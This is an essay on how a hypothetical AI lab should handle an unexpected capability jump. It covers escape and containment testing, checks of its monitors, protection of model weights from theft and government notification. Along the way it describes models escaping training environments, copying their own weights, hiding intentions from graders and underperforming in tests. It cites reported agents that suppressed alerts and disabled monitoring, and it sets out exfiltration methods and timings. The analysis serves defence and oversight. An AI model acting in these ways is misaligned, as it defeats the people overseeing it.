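A safety case for restarting RL on the prototype could begin with containment. Suppose the lab has the prototype try 3,000 times to escape from its new training environment, and it never succeeds. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts would succeed. If the model tries to escape in one of every 1,000 tasks during a million-task RL run, it will make 1,000 attempts, and the expected number of successes could still be as high as one. If monitors stop nine out of ten escapes before they do harm, the expected number of harmful escapes falls to at most 0.1.

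The calculation is optimistic. The monitors may miss the same escapes that get past the containment, and the prototype may have performed below its ability in the tests. The prototype also becomes more capable during the run, so the first result goes out of date. OpenAI's guidelines recommend repeating such attacks with checkpoints from the run. The lab could pause training automatically at every checkpoint and resume only if the newest version also fails to escape.

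The lab also needs to test its monitors, which it can do by planting several hundred examples of known misbehaviour in the training records and counting how many the monitors find. OpenAI's guidelines would add a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run has to stop, along with permanent records that neither a model nor a careless engineer can alter. The graders that reward the model should not see its written reasoning, because otherwise the model could learn to hide its intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning.

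Evidence of alignment is harder to get. One small RL run with a good result proves very little, so the lab could do a series of them, each several times larger than the one before, and measure the rates of deception and unauthorised actions after each. If the rates stay level or fall as the runs grow, the lab has some reason to try the full run. If they rise, the lab should not assume that a larger run will reverse the trend.

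The lab should train the successor last, because much of this evidence would not apply to it. For example, an environment that contains the prototype may not contain a stronger model. Before starting pretraining, the lab should be able to explain most of the prototype's jump in ability, since a lab that failed to predict that jump has little basis for predicting the next model's abilities. It should also have better security for its model weights and tests on which the prototype does not already get a perfect score.

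An outside evaluator should check at least the repairs and the escape tests, because the staff who want to restart are likely to believe they have fixed everything. If the evidence is still lacking after six weeks, the lab can extend the halt. A ten-week halt would use 58% of its lead over its nearest rival. If the lab still cannot meet its conditions by then, more time alone is unlikely to help, and it will need its rivals to stop as well.

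## Protecting the model's weights from theft

A halt keeps the hypothetical lab from building anything stronger, but the prototype's weights are still on its servers. If a Chinese developer stole them on the first day of a six-week halt, the lab would lose its nine-month lead that day. If the thief had enough chips and didn't halt, it could even be several weeks ahead on a successor by the time the lab restarted.

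Theft does more damage after a capability jump than before. Someone who steals an ordinary new model saves perhaps a few months of work, because other developers will soon have something similar. A near-general prototype may have no equivalent elsewhere, so stealing it could save the thief much more time. The thief can also ignore every limit the lab has set, run as many copies as the available chips allow, and connect them to anything.

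A lab cannot undo a leak of its model's weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites these cases and counts at least one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the best of its time.

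Those leaks were public, but a developer may never learn of a theft by a state. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. In a 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army. A state could keep a stolen model just as secret, so a lab that sees no sign of theft has only weak evidence that its weights are safe.

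### Who might steal the weights

Capable states have the widest choice of methods. They can stockpile zero-days, tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab, pick up signals that leak from computers, threaten staff or get their own candidate hired. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and an estimate that North Korea spends around $400 million to $800 million on such operations.

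Criminal groups tend to rely on stolen passwords, fraudulent emails and outdated software. A breach at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Criminals who stole the weights could demand a ransom for them or sell them.

Thieves could also run the model themselves. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the prototype's 4 terabytes would fit on 21 chips, or three eight-chip servers. Thieves would need a large data centre only to run many copies, for example to automate AI research.

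Insiders are already past most of the defences. They may act for money, under threat or from conviction, such as a belief that the public should have the model. They aren't always employees, because a supplier's technician may have physical access to the machines. The prototype itself might also copy its weights out of the lab's systems. It would probably have to use permissions that the lab had given it, so many of the measures against insiders also work against the model.

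### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the attackers it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with a second factor, regular software updates, access logs |
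| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by several people, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
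| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, and a lab cannot make up for a gap in one area by doing more in another. Excellent network security does not protect the weights if a visitor can reach the servers. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

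A near-general prototype probably needs SL5. Even a state that can run more than 100 serious operations a year saves its best people and tools for a handful of them, and a model that could do most intellectual work would be an obvious target for one. News of the jump in capability could therefore raise the level of security the lab needs, which is another reason for the lab to be careful about how it explains a halt.

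In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. No combination of standard products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Intelligence agencies know how such attackers work and have long experience vetting people. SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence, which a company would struggle to build alone.

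The experts disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore a rough target, and a lab that reached it would still have no guarantee against theft.

### Where the leading labs stand

No leading lab is known to have published its security level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs had not made their levels public and that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A lab that allows this doesn't even meet SL2.

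Companies sometimes say which attackers they are trying to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security, called ASL-3, meant to stop criminal groups, industrial spies and most employees from stealing the weights. It did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. Its goal was therefore roughly SL3, except for the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic has added many protections since then, but nothing public suggests that it or any other lab is close to SL5.

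SL5, the highest level, takes years to reach. Companies have to build facilities, order special hardware and train teams, so a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. The proposal dates from August 2026, so a lab that asked the government for help that month would have found no agreed plan.

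### What a lab can do on the first day

The hypothetical lab has already cut the number of people who can use the prototype to 60. Permission to use a model is separate from permission to read its weights, and almost none of the 60 need to read them. Evaluators, for example, just send questions and get answers. The only people who may need to handle the weights file are the 5 who keep the model running, and even they rarely need to copy it.

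On the first day, the lab should therefore:

- take away everyone else's permission to read the weights, and replace the passwords and keys that gave access to them;
- find every copy and delete those it doesn't need, keeping an encrypted backup;
- cap the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights;
- save the access logs and look for signs that someone has already copied the file.

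Finding every copy of the weights may be hard. Training saves checkpoints, and one from the last few days of the run may be nearly as capable as the finished prototype. Engineers may also have put copies on a test cluster or converted the weights to another format. The lab has to record each copy it deletes, because a forgotten copy on a badly protected server might be the only evidence of a theft.

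These steps can also go wrong. If the lab removes an account that an automated system depends on, the model may stop working, and a tired engineer may restore access for everyone to get it running again.

### What takes weeks or years

Within weeks, the lab can require two people to approve any access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of being willing to steal them. If 100 people have access and any of them can act alone, there is a 63% chance that at least one is willing. A two-person rule lowers the risk to 26%, the chance that at least two are willing. With only 5 people, the rule lowers the risk from 4.9% to 0.1%.

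The rule therefore works far better when the group is small. This supports the experts who told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens. Other experts thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The calculation assumes that each person is compromised independently, which may be false if a state is recruiting within one team or has stolen two engineers' passwords.

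In the same weeks, the lab can move the prototype to isolated machines with an interface that only accepts questions and returns answers. It can plant fake weight files that set off an alarm when someone opens them, and hire outsiders to try to steal the real ones.

The developer can also review its insiders, starting with people who recently had access to the weights. Unusual downloads, logins at odd hours and attempts to get around controls are better reasons for concern than someone's nationality. A clumsy review could drive away engineers it needs or make staff afraid to report mistakes such as losing a laptop.

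Hardware protections take longer to put in place. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, so that even an administrator of the machine cannot read it. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for full-scale use. A lab without suitable chips must buy them and adapt its software, which could take months, and building a specialised data centre takes years.

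RAND generally advises companies to implement one security level well before spending heavily on the next. But a lab that needs several levels quickly may have to start the slowest parts of the higher levels early. The hypothetical lab should order its special hardware in the first week, even though the hardware may not arrive until long after this emergency ends.

### Capping outgoing data

A cap on the outbound data rate slows theft because the weights are so large. Sending out 4 terabytes takes 67 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but 46 days at 1 megabyte per second.

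A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file first. Ordinary compression might make it about 30% smaller without changing the model. A thief could also round the model's numbers, as developers often do. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 usually makes a model only slightly less capable. Rounding to a single bit would badly damage most models, though a thief with enough chips might repair some of the damage with further training.

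| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 GB per second | At 10 MB per second | At 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | 4 TB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| The same file, 30% smaller | 2.8 TB | 47 minutes | 3.2 days | 32 days |
| Numbers rounded to 4 bits | 1 TB | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| Numbers rounded to 1 bit | 0.25 TB | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

A cap on transfer speed only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the lab notices. If staff took a day to notice, a thief could copy 86% of the 4-bit version of the weights at 10 megabytes per second, but less than 9% at 1 megabyte per second, a fraction too small to be of much use alone. The lab should also limit the total data that leaves each week, because a patient thief could send small amounts that look like normal traffic.

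The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about caps. Some thought them very useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Which view is right depends partly on how many people use the model. If the lab's 200 copies of the prototype each produce 100 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, their total output is about 80 kilobytes a second, well below even the strictest cap in the table.

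Serving a million customers at once would require sending out 400 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could copy out the original weights file in less than three hours. A strict cap on outgoing data is therefore much easier to use on an unreleased prototype than on a product, and the lab should adopt one before widening access.

Anthropic has limited outgoing bandwidth since it introduced ASL-3 in 2025, when it described these controls as preliminary. It did not publish the maximum rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long stealing the weights would take.

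A network cap doesn't stop an insider from copying the weights to a fast portable drive, which could take about an hour, and walking out with it. To prevent this, the lab has to block the ports on its machines, ban personal devices near them and search people who leave. Encryption also helps if the key stays inside the hardware, because the thief can't decrypt the copy.

The cap also has to cover all digital routes combined, because ten connections limited to 1 megabyte per second each allow 10 megabytes per second in total. If software enforces the limit, an intruder who controls that software can remove it, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for hardware limits. The lab will sometimes need to move the weights between data centres and can't wait 46 days for the transfer. It will need an exception to the cap for this, and a well-informed thief will try that route first.

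### Anthropic's security work in late 2026

Amodei's November essay gives the most detailed recent account of a lab trying to protect its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods too. Security was one of its reasons for delaying its next model by six weeks.

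Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei calling the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic had fixed "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". Birchtree thinks 18,000 is far below the highest number, since other companies have used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan their own software.

The 18,000 fixes probably made theft harder, but their number doesn't show how many serious holes remain. A lab could roughly estimate that by searching the same systems twice with different tools. If one search finds 1,000 flaws, the other finds 800, and 600 appear in both, the total is probably about 1,000 × 800 / 600, or 1,333. The two searches together found 1,200, so roughly 130 remain undiscovered. The real number is likely higher, because a flaw that is hard for one tool to find is often hard for the other.

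Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own code, partly written by Claude. This removes suppliers that an attacker could compromise, and RAND recommends something similar at SL5. At SL1, however, RAND advises companies to use established security products, because homemade ones are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. Anthropic is far beyond SL1, but its new code will still need thorough checking, especially where Claude wrote it and would benefit from a vulnerability.

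Outsiders currently have little way to judge how well labs protect their weights. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei wants auditors to test this with simulated cyberattacks. Such tests would be much more informative than a count of repairs, though a failed attack by auditors would not prove that a state's attack would fail.

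### Theft of methods and distillation

A rival could benefit from the jump in capability without stealing the weights. If the jump came from a new training method, an engineer could explain the main idea in a conversation or a 1-kilobyte note. Such a note is 4 billion times smaller than the prototype's weights, so no useful cap on outgoing data would stop it.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal knowledge of AI methods and defines five security levels for protecting it. Methods are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a thief may need only to glimpse a screen. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. He had copied thousands of pages of documents but no weights.

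A thief who steals the weights gets one finished model. The method used to build that model takes longer to use, since the thief has to train a model with it, but it can improve every later model as well. It could therefore be worth more to a rival with plenty of chips, so the lab should share it with only a few people. This secrecy will sometimes hinder evaluators and safety researchers who need to know how a model was made to understand its faults.

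Distillation, which trains another model on the prototype's output, requires no break-in if the model is on sale. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, which could be sent out in 67 minutes under the cap of 1 megabyte per second. After a release, the lab would have to look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, but a thief could spread the questions across many accounts.

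Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He wants the US government to ban industrial-scale distillation. His claim about the gap is plausible, although his company loses money when others copy its models. It fits ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Fist and colleagues also want government agencies to help companies resist distillation.

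### Whether emergency hardening comes too late

The best reason to doubt that a rapid security upgrade would work is that serious attackers may already be inside the lab's network. If a state has had access for a year, new passwords and a locked room may not remove it. The strongest defences take years to build, and the lab has a lead of months.

Even an intruder who was already inside before the prototype was finished still has to find the new file and get it out, and most of the first-day measures make that harder. These measures should work fairly well against criminals and ordinary insiders, but it is much less certain how much they would slow a top-priority state operation.

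Suppose the chance of theft is 2% a week. Over 17 weeks, about the length of the lab's lead over its nearest US rival, the total chance is 29%. If hardening cuts the weekly chance to 0.5% after the first week, the total falls to about 10%. If the main threat is a state that the new defences barely hinder, the weekly chance might fall only to 1.8% and the total to 27%. These rates are invented, but they show that ineffective defences are a bigger problem than a late start.

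The same example roughly shows how much lost research the lab should accept. If strict security slows its work by 10%, it loses 1.7 of those 17 weeks. A theft by the best Chinese developer would erase its 39-week lead. Judged by that lead alone, the security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft by more than 1.7/39, or about 4 percentage points. The effective defences in the example lower it by 19 points, enough to justify even a 40% slowdown, while the weak ones lower it by about 2 points, too little to justify a 10% slowdown.

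This leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for security. It also leaves out the nearest US rival, which is less likely to steal the weights and would gain 1.7 weeks from the slowdown. A lab that worries mainly about that rival will be tempted to do too little to secure its weights. Holding all US labs to the same security standard would weaken that temptation.

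Some of the slowdown is avoidable. Researchers who work on small models don't need access to the prototype's weights, and evaluators can work through a narrow interface if engineers make it fast and reliable. SL5 is more disruptive, because a company at that level would sometimes have to leave an urgent fault unrepaired rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* treats keeping researchers productive as part of the problem. This is sensible, because researchers who find a secure system unbearable will look for ways around it, and an unofficial copy of the weights on a laptop would defeat most of the security measures.

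## Notifying governments and others outside the company

So far, nobody outside the hypothetical lab knows that the prototype exists, unless someone has leaked the news or stolen the weights. The lab now has to decide whom to tell, and its lawyers will first want to know whether the law requires it to tell anyone.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require urgent reports after harm, a security breach or deception by a model. None of them requires a developer to report promptly that an unreleased model is much better than expected if nothing has gone wrong.

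### What the law requires

California's law already applies to the leading US labs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

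- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model becoming more capable does not by itself fit any of the four descriptions, and the theft of its weights is reportable only if somebody gets hurt. A lab with a near-general prototype is most likely to have to report deception, because that requires no injury. If the prototype secretly switched off its monitoring during ordinary work, the lab would have to judge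 whether this showed a materially higher risk.

California officials would learn of the jump later. Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A lab that discovered its prototype the day after filing a summary could wait three months to report it, by which time three quarters of the hypothetical lab's four-month lead would be gone. The law also fines a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, so a promise of early notice in that framework would be enforceable.

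New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses nearly the same definitions, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but its deadlines are shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred.

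In the EU, the AI Act sets general duties, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) spells them out (GPAI means general-purpose AI). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign commit to giving the EU's AI Office a full report on a model by the time they put it on the market. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. Unlike California's law, the code covers the theft of model weights even if nobody is harmed.

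| Place | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority |
| California | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
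| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority |
| New York, from January 2027 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule | The same new office |
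| EU | Serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach or stolen weights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU | Putting a model on the market | By that date | AI Office |

The AI Act can also require notice before release. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has, or will have, "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The prototype would certainly qualify, but its predecessors would too, so the notice would show only that the lab had another large model. A lab with no plans to sell the prototype in Europe could argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

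### The EU's exemption for research

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. After the incidents of summer 2026, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Lawyers questioned whether the office had the power to investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

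A Commission official answered that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that both companies have signed the code. The code's commitment on incidents covers a model's entire life cycle, which gives the Commission's reading some support.

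Despite the exemption, the Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027 and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

The dispute matters mainly if the prototype escapes containment, because neither side claims that a jump in capability is itself an incident.

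Company policies leave a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", ones it uses internally. After an incident, OpenAI checks its legal duties and considers whether to contact anyone else. The framework has no comparable step for when a model is much better than expected but no incident has occurred.

### Who can act within days

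Since the lab can choose whom to tell first, how quickly an agency can act matters more than its formal authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute both have staff who test advanced models. They can start within days if they already have an agreement and accounts with the lab, but otherwise the paperwork could take weeks.

Government testers can have accidents too. Fist and colleagues note that the UK institute reported a cybersecurity incident in 2026 involving an agent that took unauthorised actions. The lab should therefore have the testers work on the lab's own isolated machines instead of sending them the model. Fist and colleagues also want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. A lab that calls CAISI today should not assume the news will quickly reach anyone who can act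 on it.

National security agencies can also act within days, mainly by warning the lab about known attackers and helping it secure the weights. If the prototype turned out to be good at hacking, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could also help the operators of power grids or banks prepare. But contacting national security agencies first makes military interest in the model more likely.

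The White House Accord on Super Intelligence works more slowly. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have committed to it, and President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). OpenAI agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor already working inside a lab might spot a jump in capability early, but the accord's deadlines are for building up oversight and would not help with an emergency next week.

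Regulators with legal powers have been slower still. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. The AI Office's requests for information became public about 12 weeks after that, and California sued about 17 weeks after the disclosure, which is roughly as long as the hypothetical lab's lead. These were investigations of past events, so the comparison is a little unfair. Even so, the lab should file a record with these regulators but seek urgent help elsewhere.

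### What a first notice should contain

California's incident form covers only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A report under the EU code covers more, including what the company has done, what it recommends that authorities do, and which facts it doesn't have yet. A notice about a jump in capability needs most of this information, even though there is no harm to report.

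The hypothetical lab could send a one-page notice to CAISI on the evening of the second day. It would contain roughly this:

1. What the lab observed. The prototype answered 88% of 400 expert-level research questions correctly. The previous model managed 61% under the same conditions on the same day. The gain appears in every subject the lab has tried.
2. How sure it is. The lab is about 95% sure that the jump is real, but it cannot yet say what the model can do with tools. It saw no deception in 300 trials, which still allows for deception in up to 1% of similar tasks.
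3. What it has stopped. The lab has halted AI research with the prototype, all 300 automated jobs that used it and further training. It has put its larger successor on hold.
4. Who has access. Sixty named people can use the model, and 5 of them can reach the weights. Until the day before, about 2,000 employees could use it. No customer ever had access.
5. What help it wants. The lab asks for two government testers within a week, a warning about any known attempt to break into its network, and one official as its regular contact.
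6. When it will report again. It will write in seven days, or within 24 hours if the prototype escapes, someone steals the weights or a test shows that the model can break into well-defended systems.

The notice should leave out how the lab trained the prototype and where it keeps the weights, because nobody needs that information to respond in the first week. It should also be short, because officials will forward it, and a long document with technical annexes would spread more secrets each time it was forwarded.

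The statement of confidence protects both the lab and the reader. If the jump turns out to come only from a better test setup, the lab can correct its estimate without having misled anyone. But officials will pay less attention after each false alarm, so the lab shouldn't send a notice for every good score. OpenAI's wording about Astra in August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, is a good model because it separates what the company suspected from what it had shown.

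The request for help also matters, because if the lab asks for nothing, officials have to work out their own role and may do nothing or far more than the lab would like.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The fullest real example of a developer announcing a jump in capability and limiting access is from April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything as good.

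In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This matters for Glasswing because defenders mostly need help finding flaws. Working attacks are mainly useful to attackers, though they also show defenders which of many reported flaws to fix first.

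Defenders outside Glasswing had less time to prepare than the seven-month lead over the trend suggests. They had about two months before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. They had about four months before a second company had a similar worry, when OpenAI could not rule out in early August that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber danger on OpenAI's own scale.

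Anthropic's announcement also showed competitors what had become possible. Anthropic probably couldn't have avoided this, because Glasswing's participants had to know what they were getting. The hypothetical lab would face the same problem. Under California's law, a lab can let an outside body test a model without deploying it, but letting a bank use the model to check the bank's own software probably counts as deployment. The lab would then have to publish a transparency report, so it could hardly keep a limited release to defenders secret.

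Giving defenders early access also works better for some dangers than for others. Fist and colleagues cite Glasswing and the US government's 30-day early-access programme as ways to let defenders patch software first, but think something similar would be much harder in biology. Defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities in a month. If a model is unusually good at AI research, there is no obvious group of defenders to give it to, and sharing it with other labs would speed up the race.

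### The case for telling early

A lab that tells officials about its prototype in the first days can get help with security while that help is still useful. Telling them may also be the only way for the lab to learn what its rivals have. Officials who hear from several labs can tell whether the advance is one company's luck or something all of them are about to find. They can also ask every leading lab the same questions on the same day, which a company can't easily do without raising legal concerns.

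Early notice also matters for legitimacy, because if sixty people decided in private what to do with a near-general prototype, they would have enormous influence over everyone else. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier labs largely set their own rules for managing risks, and argues for public standards and independent checks. OpenAI would benefit from rules that bind its competitors, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

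Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. If officials learn of a near-general prototype late or from outsiders, they will reasonably wonder what else the lab is hiding.

Some evidence suggests that a lab should not expect leniency in return for early notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office still found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and sent its formal requests.

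### The case against

Officials might leak the news, but telling them adds little risk when thousands of employees may already know. Suppose 20 officials read the notice and each has a 2% chance of passing the news on. The chance that at least one does is 33%. But 2,000 employees have already used the prototype, and if each has just a 0.1% chance of talking, the news has an 86% chance of getting out anyway. The officials raise this to 91%. In the earlier example, news of the jump shortened the lab's lead over its nearest US rival by almost six weeks, so the extra 5 percentage points shorten the lead by about two days on average. These probabilities are invented, and the officials would add much more risk if only ten people had seen the model when the lab found the jump.

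The risks of seizure and military use are harder to dismiss. Once a government knows the prototype exists, it can demand access, and the lab may not be able to refuse. The lab also can't control who reads what it sends. New York's office will be able to pass summaries of internal risks to other government bodies, and California's can send incident reports to the federal government. Neither state's law would help if the federal government misused the model, because both laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

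To reduce the risk of a government seizing the prototype, the lab can notify a civilian testing institute first and leave out anything that would help someone copy the model. It could also notify an institute in an allied country, so that more than one government knows. This might make seizure more awkward, but it could also look disloyal. Telling no government offers only limited protection, because a government that learns about the prototype from a newspaper can still demand it and will be angrier with the lab. The risk of seizure is therefore a better reason to choose the first recipient carefully than to tell nobody.

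Officials might also speed up the race by treating the prototype as a national advantage and urging the lab to build its successor before China catches up. This is a real possibility, judging by Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that the United States can't pause because China won't. The lab can make it less likely by describing the dangers as concretely as the capability. Officials told only that the model is months ahead may want to press the advantage, so the lab could add that it can't yet tell whether the model would escape, which is a reason to wait. This might not work, and a lab that expects strong pressure to speed up could reasonably limit its first notice to testers and security staff.

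Finally, a notice to the government can be used in court, where it is very good evidence of what a company knew and when. When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta drew on the company's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

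But secrecy didn't protect OpenAI either. The complaint also accuses it of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has been extensively transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has. No court has ruled on these claims.

The law partly protects a lab that reports a danger. In the EU, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice. California exempts the reports it receives from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't keep them from the attorney general, who enforces the law. The lab's legal position depends mostly on how it responds to the danger. The notice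 will hurt it in court if it carries on as before, but is probably its best defence if it has already cut access and halted training.

### Which facts to share with whom

Karnofsky recommends selective sharing, which means giving out information that mainly makes AI safer and being careful with information that mainly makes it more powerful. Some information does both. Proof that a model is dangerous, for example, is often also proof that it is very capable. He suggests sharing such information case by case with cautious developers but not with the public, though he leaves open who counts as cautious.

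The lab can apply the rule by asking what a careless rival could do with each fact in the next month:

| Fact | How sharing it lowers risk | What a careless rival gains | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype found a hole in widely used sandbox software | Others can close the same hole | Almost nothing | The software's maker at once, other labs as soon as there is a fix |
| The prototype hid a mistake, and a particular test caught it | Other labs can run the same test | Very little | Other labs and, later, the public |
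| The prototype's research scores are far above the trend | Officials can prepare | Knowledge that there is a breakthrough to find | The testing institute and a few officials |
| How the lab guards the weights | Security agencies can look for gaps | Help with a theft | Only the people securing the weights |
| The change in training that caused the jump | Evaluators can study the cause of any faults | The breakthrough itself | A few evaluators under strict terms |

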